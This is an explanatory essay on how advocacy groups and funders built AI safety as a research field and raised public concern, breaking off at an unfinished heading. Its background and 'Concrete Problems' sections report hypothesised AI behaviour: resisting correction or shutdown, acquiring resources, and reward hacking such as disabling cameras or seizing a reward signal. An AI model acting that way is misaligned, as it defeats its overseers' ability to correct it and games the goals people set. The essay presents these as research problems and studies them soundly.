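# How advocacy organisations built AI safety as a research field and raised public concern about AI

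## The organisations and what they set out to do

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2000, a small set of non-profits, funders and campaign groups has tried to establish it as a scientific field and to persuade the public that the danger is real. These groups mainly worry that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

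Definitions of AI safety differ. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simpler definition that covers any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harms caused by AI systems. This would include studies of biased hiring programs as well as runaway machines. They argue that researchers and organisations in the field do not talk as if they accepted this definition. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) found a similar split in American policy. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and bias as safety failures, whereas SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a system could meet one standard and fail the other. Research and advocacy on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, is usually called AI ethics.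 *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* notes that commentators often present AI ethics and AI safety as directly opposed camps.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered. Sandberg (2024) makes the same distinction in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

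Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Campaigners sometimes define it by power instead. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. This definition assumes much of the danger, which the first definition leaves open.

People in this community also share their p(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Two people who both answer "10%" may define doom differently or have different time periods in mind.

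Much of these organisations' money and many of their staff come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good. Its interest in AI follows from how it chooses causes. Coefficient Giving (2025), the field's largest private funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how much philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further money could achieve). A threat to everyone alive ranks as high as possible on importance, and for years hardly anyone funded work on the threat from AI. Tractability is much harder to establish. The funder concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative when the goal is to make a catastrophe less probable (its example is bioterrorism),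 and in those cases it relies more on qualitative comparison.

Wang traces the worry that advanced AI would escape human control to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the dominance of the machine would come nearer as machines grew more capable. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, which he called an intelligence explosion. A machine clever enough to improve itself would then find further improvements, and would soon far exceed human intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from this idea. Such a machine would not automatically share human morality, and nobody knows how to specify human values completely. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives to preserve itself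 and acquire resources, a claim the philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended. The reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more resources. So a system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, and if it were far more capable than its overseers it would probably succeed. The argument needs all of these steps. Self-improvement might run into diminishing returns, AI systems might not pursue goals so single-mindedly, or people might find and fix the errors while the systems are still weak enough to correct.

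### From building Friendly AI to preventing disaster

The oldest of the organisations set out to build smarter-than-human AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards such AI. Until 2006, the purpose it gave on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

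*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" as a technical term and set out the design features and cognitive architecture that would make an AI benevolent. The same year, Yudkowsky posted an announcement on a technology news site, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. It said the institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the "seed AI" that would become the first AI beyond human level. Meanwhile, the institute was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

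MIRI dates the change of heart to between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realised that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem in its own right. The field now calls that problem alignment. The 2001 announcement describes a plan to build such a system, and it is better evidence of the founders' intentions at the time than later accounts, which can be milder. When Open Philanthropy explained a grant to MIRI, for example, it described the founding mission as one to "help humanity prepare".

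### Who does what

MIRI became a research institute, and from 2013 to 2018 it worked mostly on foundational mathematics that it thought relevant to alignment. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded, brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study what it called big-picture questions for civilisation. AI was one of several subjects it studied.

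Some organisations bring other people together. The Future of Life Institute held a conference of AI researchers in Puerto Rico in 2015 and has organised open letters since then. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, runs competitions, workshops and fellowships. It also operates a computing cluster that supports about 20 research labs, according to its *About us* page. The center gathered about 600 signatures from AI researchers and public figures for a statement on AI risk.

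Open Philanthropy was the main funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). GiveWell's connection with AI predates Open Philanthropy's grants. Its *Singularity Summit* (2010) reported that followers had asked several times for its views on the Singularity Institute and on the value of donating to it.

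Some groups, such as ControlAI, campaign for laws. ControlAI calls for a prohibition on superintelligent AI, and its *About Us* lists draft bills for the UK and the US, media coverage, videos and outreach to policymakers. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a legal form that allows far more lobbying than MIRI's charitable 501(c)(3) status. Other groups organise protests. PauseAI's *About Us* describes a network of volunteers and national chapters who want to pause frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, until developers can prove it safe and it is under democratic control. Stop AI, a separate group, has taken direct action against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

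Secondary timelines disagree about some dates. Timelines Wiki, for instance, dates the Singularity Institute's change of name to MIRI as 2012 in one summary and 2013 in another, while MIRI gives 2013. The list below uses the organisations' own dates where they provide them, as the Future of Life Institute does in *Our history*. ControlAI's year comes from *ControlAI*, a profile on the job site Built In. GovAI, a research group that started in Oxford and studies how to govern AI, wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) only that it had begun ten years earlier.

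| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute, at first for three years |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| May 2014 | The Future of Life Institute holds its launch at MIT |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, starts funding AI safety |
| About 2016 | GovAI begins |
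| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell |
| 2022 | The Center for AI Safety begins |
| 2023 | ControlAI begins, according to Built In |
| May 2023 | Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht |
| 16 April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |

The only closure followed a long dispute inside Oxford. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

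### One body, several roles

Some of the organisations do several kinds of work, so they are hard to sort by function. The Future of Life Institute convened the 2015 conference and opened a grant programme for AI safety research the same year. In 2017 it produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, and in March 2023 it published the open letter that called for a pause on training AI systems larger than GPT-4. Volunteers ran it at first. It now has more than 20 full-time staff, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking, according to its *About us* page. The Center for AI Safety also campaigns, does its own research and supports other people's.

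An organisation that funds researchers and also asks researchers to sign its letters may be asking people who hold or want its grants, which matters when judging its claims. Three of the organisations have also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Open Philanthropy had granted over $20 million to the Future of Humanity Institute by July 2022. The forum's article on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists over $14.7 million for MIRI, and its article on the *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million for that institute, which also makes grants.

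The same people also support each other's work. ControlAI's website carries an endorsement of its campaign from Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI takes credit for the Canadian Parliament's hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where the witnesses included two people from ControlAI, the head of MIRI, and Aguirre and Max Tegmark from the Future of Life Institute. Agreement among colleagues who share premises, and in some cases funders, is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately, though this does not make their testimony wrong.

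Evaluations of advocacy groups can also lack independence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by the forum user lgonza and a co-author, ranks ControlAI's work among the fastest and most resource-efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British political history. The writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI was able to comment on the draft. They disclose this at the top and published the components of their assessment for others to criticise, but someone unconnected to ControlAI should still redo the comparison.

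It is just as hard to tell from the organisations' own accounts who deserves credit for the field itself. MIRI claims a central role in building it, and Coefficient Giving claims to have "jumpstarted" it. The Future of Humanity Institute claims a part in creating several new fields, including AI alignment and AI governance. These claims are roughly compatible, but each organisation has an interest in taking credit.

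### Experts first, the public later

From the beginning, and for most of the period, the organisations tried to persuade a small number of well-placed people. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, complained that the Singularity Institute had left politics out. The institute predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and it considered government rules unnecessary anyway because the most advanced projects already tended towards Friendliness. On that view, the people worth convincing were the people building AI.

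The Singularity Institute did seek an audience, though the people it reached were enthusiasts. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, from 2006 to 2012, and Yudkowsky's essays gave rise to LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. In a 2011 strategic plan, the institute valued the summit for bringing its message to more people and LessWrong for recruiting supporters. After 2013 the institute, by then renamed, cut back its outreach to concentrate on mathematics.

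There was a decent argument for starting with experts. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) draws on research into epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy project. Such networks tend to persuade governments when the issue is uncertain and salient and respected data exist. They are also more persuasive when they have access to decision-makers, get involved at an early or technocratic stage, have aims that fit existing institutions, and are credible and more united than their opponents. Belfield judged that AI researchers had met these conditions fairly well between 2013 and 2019. New institutions were appearing quickly. Belfield lists nine between December 2014 and November 2017, including the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, the AI Now Institute and OpenAI, then a non-profit. The list mixes safety with ethics, so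 not all of this growth can be credited to the safety organisations.

*Slaughterbots* is an exception to this order. The Future of Life Institute released the film more than five years before the pause letter and counts more than 100 million views for it across channels. But the film was about weapons that choose their own targets, not superintelligence.

The organisations' public appeals about AI safety date mainly from 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, giving millions of people the chance to try a capable AI system. The open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the founding of PauseAI all came within about three months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also moved much of its effort into communicating with a broad audience. PauseAI's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By May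 2024 it was coordinating protests in thirteen countries, and in June 2025 it held what was then its largest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office.

Advocacy organisations kept trying to persuade elites while they campaigned to the public. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It says that over 125 UK lawmakers support its campaign, partly because members of the public have sent them thousands of messages. If so, campaigning to the public has also become a way to persuade lawmakers, but this is ControlAI's own explanation of its success, and the lawmakers may have had other reasons.

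### How the two tasks affect each other

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) argues that research and regulation have to advance together because neither is enough alone. Established scientists in the field can endorse public warnings, and public concern gives politicians a reason to consult those scientists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further, arguing that a broader base of ordinary supporters may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. This has some merit, since a movement with few supporters outside its own forums has little other support when a sympathetic official leaves office. The field also grew up largely apart from universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that it may have lost some of academia's strengths while avoiding its problems.

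But the tasks can also conflict. Belfield expected the experts' window of influence to shrink as the subject became more political, and a mass campaign deliberately makes it more political. MIRI now holds that alignment is not on track to be solved in time and that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until it is solved. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, tells prospective researchers that a thriving research field will drive progress towards safe AI. A student could believe both, since a halt would buy time for research, but MIRI's message does little to encourage a career in that research. Campaigning also strains relations with companies. Belfield lists OpenAI among the bodies that the AI community set up to understand and shape the effects of AI, but in February 2024 PauseAI gathered outside its headquarters.

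Protest movements that welcome everyone have much less control over who takes part than research institutes, which choose whom they hire. They therefore risk being blamed for the actions of people they did not choose, a risk that institutes mostly avoid. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord chat server, and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) described the renewed scrutiny that PauseAI and Stop AI then faced. Both groups condemned the violence and said that the suspect had never been a member, but opponents will not always distinguish between a member and someone who posted in the chat.

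## Persuading scientists that AI risk is a research problem

Years before anyone protested outside an AI company, advocacy organisations were trying to persuade the people who built AI systems, most of whom ignored them. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes Open Philanthropy's first inquiry into the subject as mainly an attempt to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, guessed at first that the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and did not bother to state them. By 2016 he had changed his mind, partly after hearing reports from a conference in Puerto Rico. He wrote for Open Philanthropy that no academic field could count as the home of the relevant expertise. If so, the experts' silence was poor evidence that the risk was imaginary,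 though it was no evidence that the risk was real either. This conclusion also suited Open Philanthropy, which was about to fund a new field.

Researchers also had professional reasons to keep quiet. In a conversation between co-founders of Anthropic, published by the AI company, one recalls AI researchers as "psychologically damaged by the AI winter", a slump in funding and prestige that followed earlier failed promises. Researchers had come to disapprove of ambitious predictions, and concerns about dangerous AI depended on the prediction that AI would become powerful.

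### Separate institutes or established academics

Someone who wanted research on the problem could found an institute and hire people who already took it seriously, as MIRI did. Such an institute can spend years on a question that journal editors don't yet recognise, and can choose it for its relevance to superintelligence rather than its chances of publication. If Karnofsky was right about the missing expertise, the institute also lost less by working outside the universities than it seemed to.

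The drawback is that outsiders may pick the wrong questions and have nobody nearby to tell them so. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt raised doubts of this kind in an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, a record of which Open Philanthropy published. He disagreed that AI researchers generally saw "reflection", roughly how a system reasons about itself, as an important problem, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also questioned whether developers had to build safety in from the start, since more technical safety research might let them add it later.

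The alternative was to enlist established academics. They have students and laboratories, they know how existing systems fail, and their colleagues find them harder to dismiss. But they choose their own questions, and they will describe AI risk in terms they can defend at their conferences. They also need grants, so they have a reason to sound interested in a funder's topic even if they aren't.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

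The Future of Life Institute sought to win over academics with a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Among them were Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who had written the standard AI textbook; Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the AAAI, the field's main scientific society. Sceptics who received an invitation could see that respected colleagues supported the conference.

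The organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from sharing a participant's talk or remarks without permission. They did not make the event public until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, helped pay for the event.

The organisers also ordered the programme carefully. Saturday opened with talks on law, economics, the route to human-level AI and AI's long-term future, and the afternoon covered jobs and economic growth. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed when human-level AI might arrive, but the organisers asked them in the programme to leave questions about machines' goals until four o'clock. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began then, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky on the panel. Monday covered law and ethics.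 The subject that worried the organisers most took up one of five three-hour sessions, after participants had spent two days together, with long afternoon breaks on the beach.

The institute used a similar design for its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. A participant's account, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), jokes that the trick was to invite people to hear about autonomous weapons and biased algorithms, then "sandwich an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle", so that researchers could tell their friends they had come for the other topics. The participant thought this worked because prominent researchers, including public sceptics of superintelligence, heard prestigious speakers applauded for calling for an end to the taboo on safety research. The applause is good evidence that the subject had become respectable at the conference, but weaker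 evidence that anyone changed their mind.

### The letter and the research agenda

On 11 January the institute released an open letter that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The signatories came to include Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leaders of deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. The total later passed 8,000, but the first 70 signatures are better evidence of expert opinion, because the longer list also included physicists, entrepreneurs and a journalist.

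The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces an open letter that praises the potential of AI, recommends research on making systems "robust and beneficial", and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Few engineers could object to these statements, and the letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI and was a vocal critic of long-term warnings, signed it alongside Yudkowsky.

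The research agenda attached to the letter contained more of the argument than the letter did. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) began with short-term problems, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and weapons that choose their own targets. They divided the computer science research into four areas, then covered the same four again for systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

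| Area | The engineer's question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys formal constraints | Proving things about a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again | A capable system that takes control of its own reward signal |
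| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Cyberattacks on AI in critical roles | Containing a system that may itself behave badly |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a car back to its driver | Designing a system that does not resist being switched off |

A researcher who accepted the short-term problems had already accepted the vocabulary used to describe the long-term ones. The vacuum cleaner and the system that takes control of its own reward signal both meet the stated requirement but defeat its purpose. They differ in how much damage they can do.

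Russell and colleagues argued that few people could confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, without claiming that it was near. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. A non-negligible chance, in their view, justifies a modest investment in research, just as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance. The comparison slightly overstates the case for the research, because an insurer pays out if the house burns down, whereas a study done in 2015 may turn out to be useless for machines that nobody has designed yet. Open Philanthropy named this possibility as the main risk of its own grant.

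Others in the movement presented the issue in a similar way. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) directed a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, but he opened *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* with automation, car accidents and the 2010 stock-market "flash crash". He wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and argued that society needed that time to prepare. Belfield credits the activism of 2015 with helping to shape how governments later discussed safe and beneficial AI. This is plausible, though Belfield works at the same centre, which Tallinn co-founded.

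### Ten million dollars and 300 applications

Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, explaining, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). This was a generous reading, since the letter never used the phrase "AI safety", and Musk was hardly neutral, having spoken at the conference and signed the letter. Still, the conference led researchers to sign the letter, and their signatures helped to bring in money that the institute could offer to their field.

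The institute planned to spend about $6 million in a first round. It invited proposals for projects by individuals or small teams, and for new centres for policy and forecasting. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that by the end of March about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May, and a panel made the final choice in late June. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in grants. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the grants covered about 7% of the money requested.

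Of that sum, $1.186 million came from Open Philanthropy, which described the round as the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on the subject. Its staff thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and that rejection might put talented people off the field. The money also let the institute back one-year and two-year projects and still spend all of Musk's gift, which had to go out evenly over three years, at $2 million a year.

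The programme funded both established academics and the separate institutes. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University won a grant to work on AI systems that explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, won one for systems that detect when a situation is unlike anything their designers foresaw. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI was funded to work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other teams studied the economics of AI or human control of weapons.

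Open Philanthropy also listed what had gone badly. The institute told finalists that the panel was more likely to fund requests under $100,000, and it limited overheads, the share a university takes for running costs, to 15%. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the grants seemed too small to justify a long proposal. Some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that these terms were part of the reason. It thought they might also help explain why the winners included relatively little deep learning, which was a serious gap for a programme meant to reach researchers at the front of the field.

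### The 2017 review

Eighteen months into the projects, the funder published an assessment, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The institute itself supplied the main figures, which were 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. These figures measure activity, but they do not show how many of the papers would have been written anyway, and they count attending a workshop the same as running one.

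The reviewers' sorting of the projects is more useful. Daniel Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, made most of the judgements.

- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and were unlikely to have happened without the programme.
- Six were on policy and strategy. At least some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway, and Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have paid for them.
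- Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would have been "somewhat likely" to pursue similar work regardless.
- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to SPARC, its summer programme. Open Philanthropy later supported both directly.

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, and the review gives no verdict on the rest. The reviewers were willing to call 13 projects, about a third, clearly worthwhile. That is a respectable result for a first attempt in a field that barely existed, but Dewey had low confidence in the sorting because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He was also an insider who had co-written the research agenda and helped run the grant round, and the institute's staff read the review before publication.

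Open Philanthropy judged that its money had added little to the round's wider effects, because the round would have gone ahead anyway. About eight projects won grants because of the extra funds. Six of them appeared to have gone fairly well, while two had made less progress than expected. Its technical adviser Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who sat on the review panel, had argued for eleven first-round proposals. Ten advanced and four won grants, probably because of his support. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified his time.

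The open letter may also have influenced public funding. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for including language like the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. If the wording made a difference, a small private programme had influenced a much larger public budget. The reviewers could not tell whether the grant round, as distinct from the letter, had prompted the contact. They also suspected a link to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency, but had no specific evidence.

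### Relabelled work and how to spot it

The reviewers became more worried that some proposals might address AI safety in name but "in practice continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". In 2015 Open Philanthropy had thought it fairly likely that some winners could have found money elsewhere, but had not considered this a major concern. Relabelling other work as safety research is worse, because the funder gets no additional safety research and the field looks larger than it is.

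The terms of the 2015 grant round made it tempting to present existing work as AI safety research. "Robust and beneficial" covers a great deal of computer science, and some applicants were unsure what was eligible. The grants were also small, with many of the three-year projects averaging around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. A laboratory is unlikely to change direction for that amount, but it may well re-describe a project already under way.

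Funders would turn away some of the best candidates if they rejected every proposal that continued the work in an applicant's recent papers and current grants. Russell had been writing since 1998 about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants by watching what they do. His 2015 grant was for closely related work, and it was among the projects that Open Philanthropy was most pleased to see.

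A better test is to ask the applicant what open safety problem the project addresses, what result would count as failure, and what the team would do with half the money or none. If deleting every sentence about safety would leave the experiments unchanged, the project is probably safety research in name only. Reviewers need to know the technical field to judge this, since a fluent applicant can supply a safety motive for almost anything.

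The strongest check is to compare the finalists who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one. The 2015 round had roughly 75 finalists and 37 winners, so about half of the finalists got nothing. A funder could look at what both groups had published three years later. If their work was much the same, the grants had made little difference. The comparison would be rough with so few people, and some of the losers would have found other sponsors, but a funder would still learn more from it than from counting papers. It would also help to see who stayed with the subject after the grants ran out.

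### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The most influential attempt to write the worry in the language of machine learning came in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dealt with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real AI systems. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They explained their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

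- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** it cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from a few answers that a stray phone is not a sweet wrapper.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
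- **Distributional shift:** it learned its habits in an office and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

The example of a robot that might break a vase while moving a box shows how a fable about AI can become a research problem. Designers cannot list everything the robot should leave alone, so they might penalise change in general. They could subtract from the robot's reward the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. The robot will then spare the vase, but it will also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That avoids penalising the robot for changes it did not cause, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues proposed several other approaches and suggested experiments,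 which a doctoral student could start on without any opinion about superintelligence.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately set aside the superintelligent agents that public discussion had focused on. It argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It placed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "Futurist Community" whose work had so far had little to do with modern machine learning.

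The paper was also meant to persuade. In a conversation Anthropic published, a co-founder, apparently Chris Olah, calls it "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that people already found reasonable, often from existing literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support before publication. He now thinks the list of problems "hasn't held up that well" but that the paper was an important exercise in building consensus.

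"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also had close ties to the organisations. Four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky (2016) disclosed in a blog post of the same title. Two of its authors, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the 2015 letter, and the 2015 grant round supported Christiano. The paper is therefore better evidence that the organisations' allies had learned to make their case to AI researchers than that researchers had changed their minds unprompted.

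### What leaving extinction out gained and lost

The paper had a warm reception. In an interview that Conn published as *Transcript* (2016), Amodei said press coverage had presented the authors as serious engineers. Etzioni told a reporter that they were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, because nobody had told them how to work on the problem. People worried about superintelligence also approved. MIRI's newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute carried, called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda".

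Teachers also used *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Course notes from Simon Fraser University, titled *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, say that stories about superintelligence strike many people as science fiction, then introduce the paper's example of a cleaning robot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the paper's categories, but noted that other researchers had since widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on society.

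"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out the step that makes the danger extreme, in which a system with a slightly wrong goal successfully resists correction. Its five problems cover the wrong goal thoroughly, but it only briefly mentions resistance to being switched off, as an interesting problem in its own right, although the 2015 agenda had given that problem a prominent place. A reader persuaded by the example of a robot knocking over a vase has a reason to fund some research, but no particular reason to hurry and none to stop building AI.

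The wider definition also made approval harder to interpret. Etzioni could consistently praise the paper and still reject the long-term warnings, so his praise cannot count as support for them. The definition did not help prevent researchers from relabelling old work as safety research either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* itself reported that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. A funder who wanted new work would have had to check proposals on the first two topics most carefully, because those were the easiest places to present an old project as a new one.

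Some people who worried about superintelligence objected to this sort of bargain. The blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that when companies present short-run AI work as a path to safe superintelligence, they divert money and attention from groups such as MIRI that work on the original problem. Amodei, who had joined OpenAI by the time of the interview, called his disagreement with that community "tactical". He did not rule out the extreme scenarios, and thought they would probably be the same five problems in a far more powerful system. But he wanted problems he could test, so that each experiment could correct the next. His argument is strong if weak systems fail in similar ways to strong ones, which nobody could check in 2016 because nobody had a strong system.

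## Paying for the field and training its people

A grant to an established professor pays for a few years of that professor's work. To make a field larger, a funder also has to bring in people who would otherwise have done something else, and pay for their training until somebody hires them. The organisations call this field-building. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, makes the usual argument that anyone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled their own lifetime effect, and has spent only a little time doing so. The argument holds only if the friend would not have found the problem anyway, and the training programmes have mostly not checked whether this is true of their participants.

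### Who paid, and when

In 2014 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million between them. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending at about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject. These figures are rough because they leave out computer scientists who worked on similar problems without calling it AI safety, and they count each company researcher as $300,000 of spending. Recorded spending therefore rose when several researchers moved from the two institutes to DeepMind and OpenAI, even though no one new had joined the field.

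Open Philanthropy funded much of the growth after that. Its grants for technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, according to a dataset compiled in 2026 that documents 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. The compiler warns that yearly event counts reflect what the dataset collected, not all activity, and that it covers recent years in far more detail. For example, the share of events classed as philosophy and strategy falls from 67% before 2014 to 6% after 2023, but the first percentage is based on nine events.

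Most of the 2017 figure was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, so Open Philanthropy was buying influence as well as research. OpenAI was still a non-profit, and it took in about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). In 2019 OpenAI restructured to take investors' money, and it later became one of the companies whose products worry safety funders most. Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

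The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a second large donor in February 2022. By August it had given $18.7 million to AI safety recipients identified in the dataset, and perhaps $32 million in all. By November FTX had collapsed and payments had stopped, and some recipients had to return money. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, had received $6.6 million from the fund in July. It also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year, which left it better placed than groups that had relied on FTX alone.

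### Did governments overtake the philanthropists?

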